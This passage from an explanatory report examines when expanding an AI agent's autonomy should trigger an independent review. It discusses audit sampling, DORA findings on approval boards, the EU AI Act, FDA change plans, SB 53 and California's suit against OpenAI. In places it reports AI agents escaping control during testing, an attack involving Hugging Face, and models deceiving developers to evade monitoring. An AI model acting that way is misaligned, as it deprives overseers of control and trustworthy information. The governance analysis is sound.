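Auditors can check only a sample of contributions. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the chance falls to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Even after 17 passes in a row, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 16%, so a laboratory could not treat them as proof that its staff understand nearly everything. When failure rates are low, auditors would do better to add targeted checks, for example on large changes that nobody seems to have read.

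The audits have not been tried, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading criteria are immature. The pilot they suggest would not require the laboratory to stop anything. Their design also relies on engineering and research leaders to enforce a hold that delays their own work, while auditors only monitor compliance. An auditor who depends on the laboratory for money or continued access may hesitate to give a failing grade, so Bodkin and colleagues favour compulsory audits in which the laboratory cannot choose its auditor.

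### Whether outside approval makes software safer

The best-known evidence against independent approval comes from DORA, a long-running research programme on how organisations deliver software, now part of Google. *Accelerate* (Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, 2018) reported from DORA's surveys of software professionals that teams needing approval from a manager or board outside the team released changes less often, took longer to deliver them and were slower to restore service after a failure. Their changes failed about as often as other teams'. Forsgren and colleagues concluded that external approval was worse than having no approval process. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failures, and found that organisations requiring it were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

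This is a serious objection, because the boards were supposed to prevent failures. There are plausible reasons they didn't. Board members often know little about the system they are approving, and a board that spends an hour on 50 changes has 72 seconds for each. Waiting for approval also encourages teams to combine many changes into one large release, which is harder to test and repair.

However, the surveys do not show that the boards caused the poor results. A company with fragile software or a history of outages has more reason to create a board, so the poor results could have led to the boards. Respondents also reported their own team's performance and could choose only among broad ranges for the failure rate.

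The larger problem is that DORA counted minor and disastrous failures alike. It measured the share of changes that degraded a service and needed a repair, whether the result was a slow web page or a lost database. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year and 1,000 of them cause failures, including two disasters. A board that prevented only the two disasters would reduce the failure rate from 10% to 9.98%. That might save the company, but the survey could not have detected the difference.

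DORA's findings are therefore good evidence against sending every routine change to a board, but they provide little evidence about rare, severe harms. The surveys also covered boards that approved only high-risk changes. Such selective review did not correlate with delivery performance, which suggests that it need not slow a company down, but this does not show that the reviews prevented anything.

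Tarn could follow this pattern by leaving routine changes to colleagues and automated tests, as DORA recommends. The risk officer would review only changes that let the agent do something irreversible, reach much more data or money, or alter its own monitoring. If only two of a week's 50 changes needed her review, she could spend 30 minutes on each in an hour, instead of 72 seconds on each of the 50. She would also need a deadline for her decisions, since teams have more reason to avoid a slow review. Tarn should give her enough staff to decide within a week, and keep the agent's permissions unchanged until she does.

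## When the law requires a new review

Tarn can set its own rule for which changes go to the risk officer, and it can drop that rule in a busy month. A legal requirement is harder to drop, but few laws require a review before an AI agent gets more autonomy, and many let the company review its own system.

| Rule | What triggers a review or report | Who reviews | Must the company wait for the result? | In force in December 2026? |
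|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | First sale or use, or a substantial modification | Usually the provider | Yes | No, starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US medical device rules | First sale, or a significant change outside an authorised plan | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Yes, for most devices with significant risks | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Release, internal use or a serious incident | The developer | Only if its own policy says so | Yes |
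| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer | Only if its own policy says so | No, starts January 2027 |
| US bank guidance on models | First use or a significant change | Bank staff who did not build the model | Does not cover AI agents | Yes |

### First sale or use

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in certain products. Before selling such a system or putting it to use, the provider, usually its developer, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself and does not need independent approval.

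One requirement is human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if the system appears dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act does not clearly specify how much the overseers must understand. A deployer could also appoint a competent overseer but send that person more requests than anyone could read.

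None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

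### Wider permissions for an unchanged model

A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system will require a new conformity assessment. A change counts if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition applies to the whole system, so wider permissions can count even if the model stays the same.

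Suppose a retailer uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and a recruiter reads each application before rejecting anyone. The retailer then lets the system reject the lowest-ranked half automatically. The model has not changed, but the recruiter can no longer prevent a bad rejection. If the original assessment relied on the recruiter, the change would probably be a substantial modification. The retailer might also become legally responsible for the new assessment. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that deployers who modify a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties. But if the provider had assessed automatic rejection from the start and offered it as a setting, switching it on would probably not be a substantial modification.

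Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, supports this interpretation. He lists new tools and changes to human oversight among the changes that could affect compliance, but says the boundary needs official guidance, which the EU's AI Office was still preparing in June 2026. He also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A provider could define it broadly enough to cover levels of autonomy that no customer has tried yet.

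The Act will not cover most agents like Tarn's. Maintaining delivery-scheduling software is probably not a high-risk use, so Tarn could widen the agent's permissions as far as it liked without a conformity assessment. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually have no original assessment to compare a change against. An agent with access to a company's files might also start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, even though nobody had decided to use it for that.

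### Changes a regulator authorises in advance

In the US, manufacturers need the FDA's permission to sell most medical devices with significant risks, and need it again before making changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Software that is retrained often could need repeated submissions. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the future changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

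Suppose a hospital uses software that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating. The authorised plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to reduce false alarms if it still catches at least 92% of cases overall and 90% in every age group. The manufacturer can immediately release a retrained version that catches 93% overall and at least 91% in each group, with a quarter fewer false alarms. If the new version caught only 86% of cases among patients over 80, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan, even though its overall score had improved.

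The manufacturer then wants the software to adjust a patient's medication by itself instead of warning a nurse. Adjusting medication is a new intended use, so it needs a new submission, even if the model is identical.

The plan works like a gate with criteria fixed in advance, except that an outside regulator has agreed to them. Of the rules discussed here, it comes closest to combining an oversight review with frequent updates. Its main weakness is that the FDA authorises each device's plan separately, while hospitals connect devices to each other. Schnurr gives a hypothetical European example in which one system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the scores to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm could then become less reliable, even though nobody had changed it, because the hospital had tuned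 it to the old scores.

### Banks and voluntary guidance

US regulators have long expected banks to have each model checked by people who did not build it and who have enough influence to get it changed. The April 2026 revision of this guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in Bodkin and colleagues). That is a fair reason not to apply rules designed for credit-scoring models to agents unchanged, but the exclusion leaves banks without a standard for deciding when an agent needs another review. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) notes that banks remain responsible for governing the systems the guidance leaves out.

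Joshi and colleagues also cite an account of financial firms that relaxed approval requirements in small steps, until they governed a powerful agent as if it were still a cautious pilot. According to the account, "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". Joshi and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, but it closely resembles what Tarn's engineers did with "always allow".

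Organisations can also follow voluntary guidance. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's tools and autonomy beforehand, deciding which actions need human approval and introducing agents gradually. In the US, the standards institute NIST is still developing standards for agents. A joint advisory from US and allied security agencies, which Joshi and colleagues also describe, recommends checking an agent's permissions at every action, not only when the agent starts. Customers could still require companies to follow such guidance in contracts, and courts could use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

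### Internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in covering AI models that a developer uses only internally. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months.

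SB 53 does not require the state to approve the framework or the model. A developer could give a new model broad access in January and first mention the risks in a summary in March. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework, so a developer that promises an independent review before internal use must hold one. But the penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less.

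New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed the ban. Even with the ban, the developer would have judged the risk first, and neither state would have had to approve the model before use.

The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model or system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that a separate exemption for purely internal use does not apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful ones. It is therefore uncertain how far the Act covers a powerful research model that its developer never intends to release.

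### Incidents

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act will set a general limit of 72 hours. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and investigate them. None of these rules automatically suspends the system until an independent reviewer has looked at it.

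These rules also leave out many useful warnings. Most near misses would not qualify as critical safety incidents under SB 53. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report it under the law.

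When Waymo's cars drove into construction zones, California could bar them from freeways within days because the state had issued a permit that it could restrict. AI developers don't need such a permit to test their models, so the state had to go to court after the Hugging Face attack.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity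 failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. California disputes the last claim in its complaint, alleging that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

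California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on how the court counts violations, which someone deciding whether to delay a test cannot know. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion.

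Liability has advantages over prior review. It does not delay companies that are already careful, and it makes a company pay for harm to outsiders that it might otherwise ignore. Lawsuits can also reveal internal documents. But for a team with a deadline, the launch date is certain, while a penalty may come years later or never. Because the company pays the penalty, the refund team in the earlier example would still ship unless the company passed more of the cost on to the team or made the review compulsory. A company also cannot fully pay for a disaster that costs more than its assets are worth.

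OpenAI's response to the attack does not show whether liability works. The company announced new safeguards in August, before California announced its investigation in September, so the investigation cannot have prompted them. Fear of a lawsuit may have prompted them, but so may the attack itself. Liability could even make later reviews worse by discouraging companies from writing down warnings that would help reviewers but could also help prosecutors. A court or regulator could reduce this problem by being more lenient with companies that record and promptly disclose their mistakes.

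The court could also order OpenAI to have an outsider approve future tests. That would be a true oversight review, but the order would come after the harm and apply to only one company.

### The case against wider legal triggers

If the law required an outside review of every change, reviewers would soon be overwhelmed. Suppose 1,000 companies each change a high-risk system ten times a year, and each review takes 40 hours. That is 400,000 hours, enough for about 250 full-time reviewers. If only one change in 20 needed a review, about 13 reviewers could do it.

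The EU has already had trouble preparing for its own, narrower rules. Its lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment arrangements as reasons for the Digital Omnibus. If a law makes companies wait for reviewers who are not yet available, it will delay safe products and put governments under pressure to postpone it.

Schnurr warns that a very broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which his paper appeared, although he is responsible for its conclusions. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that expects a long review may leave a known fault in place. Schnurr suggests exempting routine updates from a new review but periodically checking whether they have added up to a substantial change.

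Reviews can also produce paperwork without scrutiny. A legal deadline would not have made Tarn's risk officer examine the agent before signing her quarterly form. If the provider assesses its own system, regulators may receive a complete file that no independent person has questioned. Extra documents can make this worse by taking time away from testing.

These objections are much stronger against reviewing every update than against reviewing a few kinds of change. A law could follow the rule suggested for Tarn and require approval only for the riskiest changes, including any that remove a person who could have stopped the system. Companies could get routine changes authorised in advance, as manufacturers of medical devices do. Under EU guidance on product rules, manufacturers also need not repeat tests on parts that a change does not affect, which would shorten the remaining reviews. Legislators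 would still have to decide who pays the reviewers and how quickly they must answer, since companies will push for exemptions if approval takes months.
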